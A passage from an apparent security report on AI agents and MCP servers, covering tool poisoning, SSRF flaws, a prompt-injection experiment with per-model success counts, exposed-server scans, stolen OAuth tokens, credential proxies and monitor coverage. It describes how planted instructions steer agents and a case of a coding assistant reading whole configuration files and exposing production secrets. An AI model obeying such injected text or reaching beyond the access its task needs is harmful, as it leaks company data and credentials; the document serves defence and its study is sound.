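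Adding a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the package's contents, makes version pinning stricter. If anyone replaces the files under the same version number, the hash no longer matches and the installation fails. The hash has to cover the package's dependencies too, because malicious code in any of them runs with the same access.

Pinning without review would have protected few users of postmark-mcp. Someone who pinned version 1.0.15 was safe, but anyone who pinned the latest version after 17 September would have got the malicious one. Pinning can also worsen the problem of abandoned servers, because a pinned server does not receive security fixes until the company approves them. A private registry therefore needs someone to check regularly that each server still has a maintainer. Glow suggests approving one server per service, preferably the service owner's, and checking npm's deprecation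 status as part of the approval.

### Renewed approval when a description changes

Pinning, even with a hash, would not have stopped the WhatsApp demonstration, because the program's files did not have to change. The program presented a harmless description the first time it started and a poisoned one the second time.

The harness can close this gap by storing a hash of each tool's name, description and parameters when the tool is approved. If any of these changes, the harness withholds the new text from the model and blocks the tool until a person approves the change. For tools that a server adds later, Errico and colleagues similarly propose telling the agent that the tool is unavailable and asking an administrator to review it. They found that almost all MCP harnesses instead enabled new tools automatically.

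This control has to sit in the harness or in a gateway that can withhold descriptions from the harness. Few existing products put enough protection there, according to *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026). The paper maps published defences to the parts of an MCP system and finds that most concentrate on individual tools, leaving gaps in the host, the transport and the supply chain.

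Requiring new approval when a server's description changes would not have caught postmark-mcp, because the new line changed what the server did but not its description. It also creates work, since honest developers reword their descriptions too. It is better for the security team to approve each change once for the whole company than to ask every user.

### Containers for local servers

Errico and colleagues report that Claude Desktop, Cursor and similar clients ran local servers without a sandbox by default. A user who connects an agent to Slack through such a server may not realize that it is a stranger's program running with all of the user's permissions.

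Every server should run in a container or virtual machine with a read-only file system and its own outbound allowlist, and should not inherit environment variables or credentials from the host. The shop's email server would then have one Postmark key and one permitted destination. If its author turned malicious, he could still copy the emails that passed through it, but he couldn't read the developer's source code or SSH keys.

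Containers also help with abandoned servers. If an attacker used the flaw in the Puppeteer server, the unwanted program would start inside the container, away from the developer's files. An outbound allowlist is harder to write for this server because a general-purpose browser has to reach many sites, so it is more important to keep secrets out of the container. Containers do not stop tool poisoning, because the poisoned text is in the tool descriptions, which the server has to send out of the container to work.

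### Signed admission

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes checking a server before an agent may use it. The server publishes a small signed document at a fixed web address, giving its identity, its publisher and the most sensitive class of data it may handle. Before the first tool call, the harness verifies the signature against a list of keys that the company trusts, and checks that each key's owner may vouch for that class of data. It refuses the server if the stated class is lower than the task requires.

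Metere also keeps a closed list of permitted tools for each server, so approving a server doesn't approve all its tools. This is useful with large servers such as GitHub's official one, which had over 90 tools when Errico and colleagues examined it. Enclawed, Metere's company, uses such a list for Google's Gmail server. Its agent can search mail and write drafts, but the harness blocks calls to any tool outside the list before they reach Google.

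In tests, the system refused all 27,025 disguised tool names and all 14,378 forged documents that a language model had generated. The large number of attempts adds little evidence, because the harness accepts only exact names and a model without the private key can't produce a valid signature. A smaller set of adversarial tests was more informative. It showed that an earlier version did not properly tie a document to the server it described, and Metere added a signed list of permitted hosts.

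The signature covers facts about the server but not a hash of its code. If a trusted developer added a hidden recipient to an email tool, the document would remain valid and the tool's name would still be on the list. Metere says that the system does not stop an approved server from misbehaving within its permitted tools, and he leaves later changes in a server's tools to separate monitoring. The system also needs wide adoption to be of much use. Public servers did not publish such documents when Metere wrote, so Enclawed admits Google's server based on a locally signed entry instead.

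If a trusted author turns malicious, reviewing each update is the only one of these defences that can stop the attack before any data leaves, and it works only if the reviewer notices the change. Pinning gives the reviewer time to look. For a tool that handles confidential email, the review is worth the delay to new features, provided that urgent security fixes can be reviewed first.

### Servers that someone else runs

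When an outside operator runs the server, a company has no copy of the code to review or pin. The operator can change the program at any time without publishing a new version. The company also cannot put the server in a container or control where the server sends the data it receives.

Errico and colleagues built a remote server to show how little a user can check. It offered real software documentation and a tool for sending feedback. When an agent used the feedback tool, the server returned a request for configuration files and secrets, supposedly because the company's IT department required them. The tool descriptions could stay the same throughout, so asking the user to approve them again would not have detected the attack. A filter on tool results might have recognised the request.

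The company can still limit what it gives a remote server by issuing a token that covers only the necessary records, permitting only a few of the server's tools, and not connecting untrusted servers to agents that handle confidential data. The harness can also detect changes to tool descriptions, because it receives the descriptions whether the server is local or remote.

It matters who controls the machine that runs an MCP server, not how far away that machine is. Errico and colleagues suggest moving local servers off employees' laptops and into containers on infrastructure the company manages. The servers are then remote from the employee's point of view, but the security team can still pin their versions and restrict their connections.

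A service's own remote server is often the safest choice. For example, a company that stores its code on GitHub gives GitHub little new data by using its server, although a flaw in even a legitimate server can expose data to outsiders. A third party's remote server gives another company access to the code, often for a convenience that a reviewed local server could provide.

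## MCP and model servers exposed to the internet or reaching into private networks

A legitimate, well-maintained MCP server can still give outsiders a way into a company's private network. In October 2026, independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin announced that five organisations had fixed the same kind of flaw in their MCP servers after he reported it. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists them as Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's interministerial digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

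The flaw was server-side request forgery (SSRF), which lets an attacker make a server send requests to addresses the attacker can't reach directly. Many other MCP servers can leak data without such a flaw because their operators have left them open to the internet.

### How a request reaches an internal service

Suppose the online shop runs an MCP server that fetches product manuals from suppliers' websites. The agent supplies a web address, and the server returns the text of the page. The server is inside the shop's private network, so it can also reach a staff directory that has no password because outsiders can't connect to it. If a supplier's page contains a prompt injection, the agent may request the directory instead of a manual, and the server will fetch it like any other page.

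Checking only the address the agent supplies is not enough, because a harmless public site can redirect the server to an internal service.

The most valuable internal service on a cloud machine is often the metadata service, because it can supply temporary credentials for the company's cloud account. GitLab's *GHSA-hv85-774v-26fg* (2026) describes a flaw through which an MCP server could return those credentials in an ordinary tool result.

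The data still has to reach the attacker. An attacker who is using a public chatbot can read it in the reply, but data from an internal assistant has to leave by another route, such as a web request or an email. Some internal services also change or delete records on request, and an attacker can cause that damage without getting any data out.

### What Google, JPMorgan and the others fixed

Google's flaw was in MCP Toolbox for Databases, versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. The toolbox sanitized the parameters it received, but its HTTP client followed any redirect and never checked the IP address it was about to contact, according to MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026). The record, published in July, lists no known exploitation. Google scored the flaw 8.0 out of 10, and NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) includes no independent assessment.

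Google added DNS rebinding protection and lists of allowed and blocked address ranges to the toolbox. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* reports that the toolbox also now rejects an unsafe base address at startup instead of at the first request. An administrator can therefore notice the mistake before an agent uses the server.

JPMorgan's server searched documentation and had two tools that fetched content. One checked domains against an allowlist, but the other fetched any URL it received. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched a caller's URL, so the flaw was not in the original. Mohiuddin described the severity as medium. A single check would have covered both tools if they had made their requests through one shared function.

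Weaviate's fix restricts its Google module to Google's own API hosts. DINUM's server, which gives agents access to France's open-data platform, had fetched URLs supplied with the data. Mohiuddin also found a flaw at the security firm Rapid7, which fixed it in September. The severity of these flaws varies widely, and the Rapid7 flaw scored only 2.7.

Google's own record confirms its flaw, but Stanciuc's account of the JPMorgan and Weaviate repairs relies on Mohiuddin. He also says that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have open findings.

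### The dispute over "protocol pivoting"

Mohiuddin calls this class of attack protocol pivoting. An attacker gets in through one protocol, exploits the trust between protocols, and gains abilities available only through another. For example, an agent might receive a task over MCP and pass injected instructions to a second agent over Google's Agent-to-Agent (A2A) protocol. Because the request comes from inside the company, the second agent might obey instructions it would refuse from a stranger.

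Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec considers this a form of prompt injection, according to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support*, which covers other MCP servers, calls SSRF one of several "old web vulnerabilities in new packaging".

The critics are right about the flaw in Google's toolbox, because exploiting it takes only one protocol and a standard SSRF defence fixes it. Misplaced trust between agents is a separate problem. A safer HTTP client doesn't solve it, because the second agent could misuse an email tool just as easily. The term is useful for that problem, but applying it to every SSRF flaw in an MCP server wrongly suggests that a familiar mistake needs a new fix.

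Mohiuddin predicted in May that teams with no shared code or owner would all make this mistake, and he sees the five repairs as confirmation. The repairs suggest that the mistake is easy to make, but they don't show how common it is, because there are only five and he was looking for it.

He has also proposed security advice for the protocol, under the name Anas Mohiuddin Syed, in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026). The document is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has not endorsed it. Syed's claim that the MCP specification sets no binding security requirements is too strong, because the specification requires servers that use HTTP to check the Origin header.

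### Checking the address before connecting

A server that fetches URLs for an agent should first look up the hostname and check every IP address it gets back. It should refuse private addresses, which belong to internal networks; loopback addresses, which lead back to the server's own machine; and the addresses of cloud metadata services, which are often in the link-local range. It should then connect to the exact address it checked, without looking up the hostname again. If the response is a redirect, the server should repeat the procedure for the new URL or refuse to follow it.

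An MCP server for CKAN, a system used by open-data portals, originally accepted any address. The first fix checked the host name only as text, and some names that passed still led to the server's own machine, according to OSV. Version 0.4.106 updated the fix. Checking the numeric address is more reliable because it doesn't require a list of every name for the same machine.

ContextForge, a gateway for MCP servers, checked the IP address, but its HTTP client looked up the hostname again when it connected, which left it open to DNS rebinding. OSV's *ContextForge* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 6.6 and notes that the limitation was documented in two places in the source code. Only someone with high privileges could exploit the flaw.

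ToolHive, which runs MCP servers, used a hand-written list to identify private addresses. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54450* (2026), the list missed some IPv6 addresses that a network gateway translates into internal IPv4 addresses, including the metadata service's. On networks with such a gateway, ToolHive therefore treated internal addresses as public. A maintained library is usually safer than a hand-written list, but it also needs updates.

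If a server has a narrow purpose, an allowlist of destinations is better than a blocklist. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33060* (2026) points out that a CKAN client has no legitimate reason to contact metadata or internal services. A server that builds the address itself is safer still. The shop's server could accept a supplier's name and a product number instead of a URL, and look up the manual's location in its own records. This doesn't work for a general web-fetching tool, which needs the full address check.

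The harness may also need to check whether addresses are internal, because an MCP server can send its client the address for logging in. Eventus Security describes a flaw in the Spring AI framework, which followed such addresses without this check. An untrusted MCP server could therefore direct requests into the network of the company using the framework.

### An allowlist in the prompt

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, tested whether a written list of permitted URLs would keep an assistant away from internal services. They built TicketOracle, a concert website whose AI assistant had one tool, which fetched any URL the model gave it. An administrative service on the same machine held user records and could delete users and events. For protection, it relied on accepting connections only from that machine.

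The researchers tested seven models in April 2026. In four direct attacks, an outsider asked the assistant to probe a network port, read private records, change data, or change data through a service that returned an empty reply. In an indirect attack, the outsider planted instructions in a concert review, and an ordinary user then asked about the concert.

Each figure in the table is the number of successes in ten trials. The direct attacks ran without an allowlist, and the last column shows the planted review with an allowlist in the prompt.

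| Model | Probe a port | Read records | Change data | Change data, empty reply | Planted review, written allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

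With the written allowlist, all seven models refused every direct attack. The planted review succeeded five times against GPT-oss without the list and never with it, but its successes against Llama rose from six to ten. The review in the second test included a false claim that the list had changed, which Llama accepted. Because the researchers changed the review's wording as well as the prompt, the list may not have caused the increase.

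The ten trials also took place in a single conversation, so they were not independent. A model that had complied once might have been more likely to comply again, and Claude Opus 4.6's refusals became shorter and firmer as the requests continued. The zeros show only that these particular attacks failed, and the models might still comply if someone kept rewording them.

The researchers recommend enforcing outbound rules outside the model, but they did not test this. Like the restrictions in Lockdown Mode, such rules should apply no matter what the model has read.

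The rule also has to be enforced somewhere the request passes through. In TicketOracle, the request to the administrative service never left the machine, so a firewall at the network edge could not have blocked it. The machine's own firewall or a check in the fetching tool could have. Running the assistant in its own container would also have helped, because a container normally has a separate loopback address that leads only to programs inside it. The administrative service should have required a login in any case.

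### Scans for open MCP servers

An outsider can use an MCP server without SSRF if the server accepts connections from the internet and requires no credentials. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for remote MCP servers through FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected machines. They found 28,715 candidates and sent each one an opening MCP message. Valid replies confirmed 7,973 as live servers. A manual check of 100 of these found one that was not an MCP server.

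Of the live servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication. Another 29% used a fixed token or API key, and about 30% used OAuth, a standard way for users to grant a program limited access to an account.

Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so the share of servers that are open is a poor estimate of how many companies are leaking data. But one was a company's customer-management system, which its operator had meant for internal use. Anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

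For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) drew on eleven sources, including package registries, MCP directories and public logs of website certificates. Over four runs in July 2026, he confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them for flaws. Of the tested servers, 91.8% lacked OAuth, but that includes any that required a fixed key, so the share open to anyone may be lower. Zhou and colleagues put the share without OAuth at about 70%.

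Padilla checked for more than a login and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. One was an SSRF flaw that appeared to reach Amazon's metadata service. His evidence was that the server took 11.9 seconds to respond instead of the usual 0.3, which suggests that it attempted the connection but not that it would have returned credentials. Forty-nine of the 68 reports were still confidential when he published, so outsiders can't yet check most of them.

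The number of servers found also depends heavily on how researchers look for them. Padilla reports that the scanning company Censys counted more than 21,000 public MCP endpoints in May 2026, far more than either study confirmed. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in his third run, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Some operators may have fixed or secured their servers, while others may just have ended a test.

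A scan can't establish whether the operator meant the server to be public. A server that offers product documentation may need no login. Reading only the list of tools doesn't show whether the records behind them are real, and calling the tools to find out could expose private data or change something. A scan also doesn't show whether anyone has already taken the data, and it misses servers that are open to everyone inside a company but unreachable from outside.

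These scans look for MCP replies, so they also miss model servers such as Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware. By default, Ollama's server accepts connections only from its own machine and requires no login. If an administrator opens it to other machines without adding authentication, anyone who can reach it can use the models at the owner's expense and read instructions stored with them. An open model server may reveal less private data than an open MCP server connected to a customer database, because the harness usually stores the conversations.

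An official MCP server isn't necessarily safer to expose. Akamai, a network security company, reviewed about 300 official servers with an AI-assisted tool and reported flaws in three projects, including missing authentication. Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* rates the flaws in the server for Apache Pinot, an analytics database, at the maximum severity of 10.0. Akamai attributes the flaws to MCP leaving decisions about logins and database privileges to each developer.

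### Keeping a local server local

A server that listens only on 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, can't be reached directly from other machines. If it listens on 0.0.0.0, it accepts connections through every network interface, including any that face the internet. TROOPERS's *Breaking the Control Plane*, a conference talk summary, says that developers frequently use 0.0.0.0 for MCP servers because they think of the servers as development tools. Running a server in a container can also expose it unintentionally, because publishing the container's port often opens that port on every interface unless the developer specifies the local one.

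A local address doesn't protect a server from other programs on the same machine, including the web browser. MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing MCP servers, had this weakness (CVE-2025-49596). It was designed to run shell commands and required no authentication, because its developers expected people to use it only on secure networks. A malicious website could send it commands through the user's browser. The browser blocked websites from using the usual local addresses, but not another address that reached the same machine. The commands could run on the user's computer, where source code and keys are often stored.

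MCP Inspector originally mistakenly treated a connection from the developer's machine as if the developer had made it. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025), version 0.14.1 added a required session token, which an outside website doesn't know. It also verifies the request's origin, so it can refuse requests from unfamiliar websites.

DNS rebinding can also let a website reach a local server through the user's browser. After the page loads, the website's owner changes the site's IP address to point to the user's own machine, so the browser sends later requests there. Those requests still include the website's name, so the server can refuse any name it doesn't expect. According to GitLab, MCP's Python SDK has turned this protection on by default for some local servers since version 1.23.0. Developers who configure the lower-level components themselves still have to turn it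 on.

Before version 0.25.0, users of Google's MCP Toolbox couldn't restrict which host names it accepted. That version added a host setting, but both the host and origin settings still accepted everything by default and only produced a warning at startup, according to Rapid7's vulnerability database. Averlon's *CVE-2026-11624* lists the flaw's severity as 9.4. GitLab's *CVE-2026-9739* (2026) describes a related mistake, in which a leftover header allowed every website despite the new setting.

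Google's permissive defaults kept existing installations working. But anyone who starts the server from a script may never see the warning, so it would be safer to accept only local names by default and make users add any others.

### Authentication and network segmentation

Origin checks protect a server only against websites, because other programs can put any value in the Origin header. A server that other machines can reach therefore needs to authenticate every request. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, in *The New MCP Specification*, say that the July 2026 revision removes weak authentication methods but leaves developers to build important security boundaries themselves.

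A login alone also doesn't limit what a user may do. The NSA warns that many MCP servers with authentication don't separate permission to read records from permission to change or delete them. The shop's order server should check who is asking and whether that person may take the requested action.

Network segmentation limits the damage if one of these checks fails. The company puts its MCP servers in a separate part of the network and restricts which connections can enter and leave. The shop's order server would accept connections only from the harness or its gateway, and could connect only to the order database. If someone forgot to require a login, the server would still not be exposed to the internet, and an attacker could not use an SSRF flaw in it to reach the staff directory. The metadata service needs its own rule on the machine, because requests to it might not pass through the company's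 firewall.

This requires an accurate list of each server's connections, and someone has to update it when a server gains a tool. The work is easiest for servers with one clear purpose, which is a good reason not to give a single server access to every internal system.

Companies should also frequently scan their own public addresses for MCP servers, since a yearly audit would miss most servers that exist for only a few days. Even frequent scans can miss a server that an employee has put on an outside hosting platform. Padilla lists Vercel, Railway and Hugging Face Spaces among common choices, and says such platforms provide public web addresses without requiring authentication. The company's firewall doesn't protect servers on these platforms, so the developer has to add a login before connecting one to company data.

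## Agent credentials: Salesloft Drift and Docker Sandboxes

A login doesn't keep out someone who has a working credential. In August 2025, thieves copied data from companies that had connected Drift, an AI chat product from the software company Salesloft, to Salesforce, where the companies kept their customer records. The thieves logged in to the companies' Salesforce accounts with tokens stored in Drift, so they didn't need to deceive a model or find an exposed server.

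### What the thieves took

The thefts ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google's threat report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The thieves exported large amounts of data from many companies, including user lists, account records and support cases. They deleted their query jobs, but the logs survived, so customers could still check what data the thieves had taken.

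Larsen and colleagues think the thieves mainly wanted to collect more credentials. The thieves searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage and analysis service. According to CyberScoop, the exposed data included the text of some support cases, and people sometimes paste passwords into these when they ask for help. A company could therefore lose control of systems it had never connected to Drift.

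Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's active tokens on 20 August. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thieves had also stolen tokens for Drift's email feature and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens too, and advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised, including those for services other than Salesforce.

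Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Some later accounts omit "potentially", but not every potentially affected company could tell what it had lost. According to Cyber Daily, the security firm Tanium said the attackers had obtained its credentials from Drift and "may have been able to access" its Salesforce data.

### The token that did not work at Okta

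Okta, which sells login software, was also a Drift customer. *The Salesloft incident* (Okta, 2025) reports that the company's logs showed attempts to use a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account. The attempts failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from certain network addresses, and the thieves connected from other addresses.

Google's report lists 20 addresses that the thieves used. Eighteen were exit points of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, and the other two belonged to the cloud companies Amazon and DigitalOcean. A rule that permitted only Drift's own servers should have blocked all 20, but one that permitted all of Amazon's cloud would have let the Amazon address through.

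Such a rule works only if the supplier publishes the addresses it connects from and the service supports the restriction. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) confirms that Drift had published its addresses before the theft and that Salesforce had the necessary setting. Many other online services don't have such a setting. Okta also restricts its employees' access by address, so it had to route their traffic through a company VPN, which it describes as a significant effort. CyberScoop reports that many companies avoid address restrictions because setting them up requires manual work and help from every supplier.

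Okta's logs are good evidence that the restriction stopped these particular attempts. Comparing Okta with the firms that lost data is much weaker evidence of how well such restrictions work in general. To judge that, we would need to know how many Drift customers had the same restriction and whether any of them lost data anyway. Okta also enforces other controls that many companies don't, and it sells some of the products it recommends in its account of the attack.

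The thieves also had hundreds of other targets and little reason to persist with a difficult one. Okta's security chief told CyberScoop that the company saw only a "short burst of attempts". An attacker who specifically wanted Okta's data might have tried to send requests from inside Drift's systems, so that they came from the correct address.

Okta reported the same outcome after a second theft, beginning in late October 2025, in which attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another supplier whose software connects to Salesforce. This makes luck a less likely explanation, although the evidence is still one company's account of itself. In its post about Gainsight, Okta says its controls were essential to escaping both thefts. It also claims, more modestly, that such controls make attacks harder and give defenders time. The evidence supports that claim better than it would support a claim that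 the controls would stop a determined attacker.

### The token rules in MCP

A token usually works for whoever holds it, so the issuer has to limit what a thief could do with it. MCP's authorisation rules, which apply to servers reached over HTTP, tie each token to one server. The client names the server when it requests the token, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other. If the online shop's assistant connects to a malicious server, that server can't use the token it receives to read the shop's orders. Kale notes that enforcement has to happen on every call because the July 2026 revision removed sessions.

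The rules also forbid a server from passing a client's token on to another service. If the shop's order server needs to look up a parcel with the delivery company, it must get a separate token from that company. Otherwise, the delivery company would receive a token that also gave access to the order server, and it could not clearly tell from its logs which program had made the request.

The specification is less strict about token lifetimes and permissions. It recommends short-lived tokens and narrow scopes (the permissions a token grants), but the organisation that issues the tokens decides what counts as short-lived or narrow.

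Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment in which Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University hid decoy keys in 300 software packages called container images and published the images on public registries. In the first round of 100 images, bots first used an Amazon key after a median of 51 seconds. They had used every key within 15 minutes, so a token that lasts an hour would not have expired in time.

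Short lifetimes would have helped more with the OpenAI keys. Bots tested these soon after publication, then did not use them again for weeks. About a month after the last upload, someone emptied an account in less than 24 hours. The researchers suspect that the keys sat idle while someone looked for a buyer. A one-day key would have expired by then. In the second round, nobody ran a model with the OpenAI and Anthropic keys that had restricted permissions. Bots constantly search public images for keys, so the timings may not apply to a token stolen from an agent.

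Short-lived access tokens offer less protection when thieves also take refresh tokens, as The Hacker News reported they did in the Drift thefts. Programs often hold a refresh token, which they exchange for a new access token when the old one expires.

Okta recommends tying a token to the program that requested it. With DPoP, an extension to OAuth, the program holds a private key and signs each request, so a stolen token doesn't work without the key. Mutual TLS, in which both sides of a connection present a certificate, can do the same. The table shows how each restriction would probably have affected the Drift thefts.

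| Restriction on the token | Likely effect on the Drift thefts |
|---|---|
| Works at one service only | None, because the thieves used the tokens at the services they were meant for |
| Narrow scope | Fewer kinds of record exposed, if Drift did not need them all |
| Short lifetime | Little, if the thieves could also use the refresh tokens |
| Works from listed addresses only | Blocks the thieves unless they can connect from Drift's servers |
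| Works only with the program's private key | Blocks the thieves unless they steal the key as well |

MCP's rule in the first row is still useful because it prevents one server from misusing a token at another. But a company that connects its agents through MCP also needs the other restrictions, which the service that holds the data has to enforce.

### An agent that read its own secrets

Drift's customers had entrusted their tokens to a supplier, but a company's own agent can also expose credentials by reading them. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a case from NordLayer, which sells network security software. During a routine code review, a coding assistant couldn't find a configuration file and read far more of the computer's settings than it needed. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files, which exposed production passwords and tokens for a human-resources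 system.

When an agent uses a remote model, the secrets it reads go to the provider in the next prompt, and an allowlist can't prevent this. Even if the provider never misuses them, the company has to replace them because it no longer controls every copy.

This is a vendor's account of one case, and it doesn't show how often agents do this. The problem is plausible, though, because reading a whole file is a normal way for an agent to find one setting. It is safer to keep the secrets where the agent can't read them.

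### How a credential proxy works

A credential proxy lets an agent use a secret without having it. Suppose a developer at the online shop runs a coding agent in Docker Sandboxes, a product that gives each agent its own small virtual machine. She stores her Anthropic key on her computer, outside the virtual machine, and the agent inside sees only a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`.

When the agent needs the model, the harness sends a request containing the placeholder instead of the real key. A proxy on the developer's computer intercepts the request and checks whether the destination should receive the Anthropic key. If so, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request over an encrypted connection. A request to any other permitted site leaves without the key, and the placeholder is useless to whoever receives it.

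Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that the proxy adds these keys only to encrypted requests. The proxy has to decrypt each request to change the header, so it shares some drawbacks of TLS inspection. Some programs check the format of a key when they start and reject an ordinary placeholder. An experimental Docker feature lets the developer choose a placeholder in the format these programs expect.

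In NordLayer's case, a credential proxy would have protected any key that the assistant's programs sent in a web request, because the configuration would have contained only a placeholder. It would not have protected a password that someone had left in a project file. This kind of proxy also can't protect the passwords that most database programs use, because those programs don't send them in HTTP headers, where the proxy could insert them.

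Domain allowlists can't check whose account receives the data, but the proxy can also help with this. If it always replaces the agent's credential with the company's, a request to a permitted service can reach only the company's account. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists a flaw, published on 8 October 2026, that meant Docker's proxy didn't always do this. The proxy removed extra credentials only if it recognised them as placeholders, so the agent could send a stranger's credential alongside the real one, and some services might have accepted the stranger's. A proxy should remove every credential the agent supplies before adding its own.

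Secrets can also return to the sandbox in a response, for example when a user logs in and the service issues a new token. Docker's proxy hides these tokens from the agent, but another flaw published the same day let some through because one part of the proxy treated hostnames as case-sensitive and another didn't. Every part of a proxy should convert hostnames to the same form before comparing them. Docker also warns that its filter for another type of secret can't recognise every form in which a service might return it.

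Incoming requests can also carry credentials into a sandbox. Daytona (2026), a sandbox provider, fixed a flaw in April that let code in some sandboxes obtain the credential of the account that launched them. The credential could give access to the organisation's other sandboxes, and its misuse would have looked like ordinary activity in the audit logs. Daytona's proxy now removes the credential before the request reaches the sandbox.

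A gateway can manage credentials for MCP servers in the same way. *AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source gateway from the security company Tuskira. The agent sends a key that works only at the gateway, along with the name of a profile listing the tools the agent may use. If the profile permits the call, the gateway adds the real credential for GitHub or another service. An administrator has to tie each gateway key to a profile, because anyone who steals an untied key can choose any profile.

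None of these designs stops an agent from misusing a credential at a permitted destination. If a prompt injection causes the agent to publish private code on GitHub, the proxy will add the GitHub token to that request as well. So the token still needs narrow permissions, such as access to a single repository.

### What the developer approved in Docker Sandboxes

A credential proxy also depends on who decides where each secret may go. In Docker Sandboxes, the allowed destinations come from a kit, a packaged configuration for an agent. Developers can install kits written by other people, so Docker added an approval step in version 0.43.0, released on 15 September 2026. When a third-party kit needed a key, Docker showed the developer which domains would receive it and recorded the decision.

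Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security firm Endor Labs, found that the proxy never used the recorded domains. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) explains that the proxy checked only whether the developer had approved the service, for example Anthropic, and then took the destination from the current version of the kit. If the kit's author changed the destination in an update, the proxy would send the real key there without asking again.

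Docker's design wrongly relied on a kit keeping the destinations the developer had approved. Invariant's WhatsApp demonstration exploited a similar weakness, in which a tool's description could change after the user approved it. In both cases, the software tied the approval to a name, so it still applied after the destinations or description changed.

Kennedy demonstrated the flaw (CVE-2026-136998) with a dummy Anthropic key and a test server on his own computer. Thirteen built-in integrations used the same code, including those for OpenAI, GitHub and Google, but he tested only Anthropic's. The Hacker News knew of no attacks that used the flaw. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* points out that the attack defeats the product's main promise, that keys never enter the sandbox where the agent runs. The promise was still literally true, because the key went from the developer's computer to the attacker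 without entering the sandbox.

Kennedy rates the flaw 6.9 out of 10 on the newest version of the standard severity scale, while Docker rates it 5.6, partly because they disagree on whether to count harm to the account that the stolen key opens. That harm is the main concern for a developer. A thief could run up charges with a model key or change the developer's code with a typical GitHub token.

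Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0 on 30 November. According to PCQuest, the proxy now adds a secret only when the destination is approved. Docker keeps separate lists for API keys and OAuth tokens, so approving a domain for one doesn't approve it for the other. If a kit requests a new domain, Docker asks the developer again. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* reports that an approval that lists no domains now counts as no approval.

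The fix adds some work for automated jobs, where nobody is present to answer a prompt. Docker then starts the sandbox but withholds the credential, so a job may fail after a kit adds a domain. A team can avoid this by approving the kit's domains before the job runs. The extra work is small and worthwhile, since the alternative is to send a key to a destination that nobody has checked.

Approvals still apply to a service rather than to a single kit. Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), which reproduces Docker's description of the flaw, says that an attacker's kit could reuse an existing approval. Docker's documentation suggests that a second kit could still do this after the fix if it requests the same service and domains. That kit could not send the key elsewhere, but it could use the key at the real service. Secrets are also available to every sandbox on the computer by default. Developers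 who try unfamiliar kits should therefore limit each key to one sandbox.

Without relying on Docker's check, companies can pin each kit to a reviewed version with a hash, as they would an MCP server, and keep an outbound allowlist on their own firewall. Kennedy found that a malicious kit could add its own server to the sandbox's allowlist without prompting the user, so that list could not be relied on if the check failed.

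Anyone who used third-party kits with an affected version should consider replacing their keys as well as updating. Logs from those versions show which connections the proxy allowed, but not whether it added a key to them. An administrator can search the logs for unfamiliar destinations, but could miss a stolen key if the attacker chose a plausible domain.

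## Gateways and monitors: which actions they see and what they recognise

A log such as Docker's covers only the traffic that passes through the proxy, and only the details the proxy records. The gateways and monitors that companies install to catch leaks have similar limits. An agent may act through a route that the product does not cover, and the product may fail to recognise a leak in the traffic it does cover.

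### Fifteen replayed actions

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) measured how much of an agent's activity reaches the controls around it. It listed 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect. These include tool calls over HTTP or to a local MCP server, shell commands, direct network connections, jobs that the harness hands to a scheduler, and background processes that outlive the tool call that started them.

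The experiment covered four of these paths with 15 actions. Seven were tool calls, some over HTTP and some to a local server. The other eight wrote files, started processes, accessed credentials or sent data directly to the network, all without a tool call.

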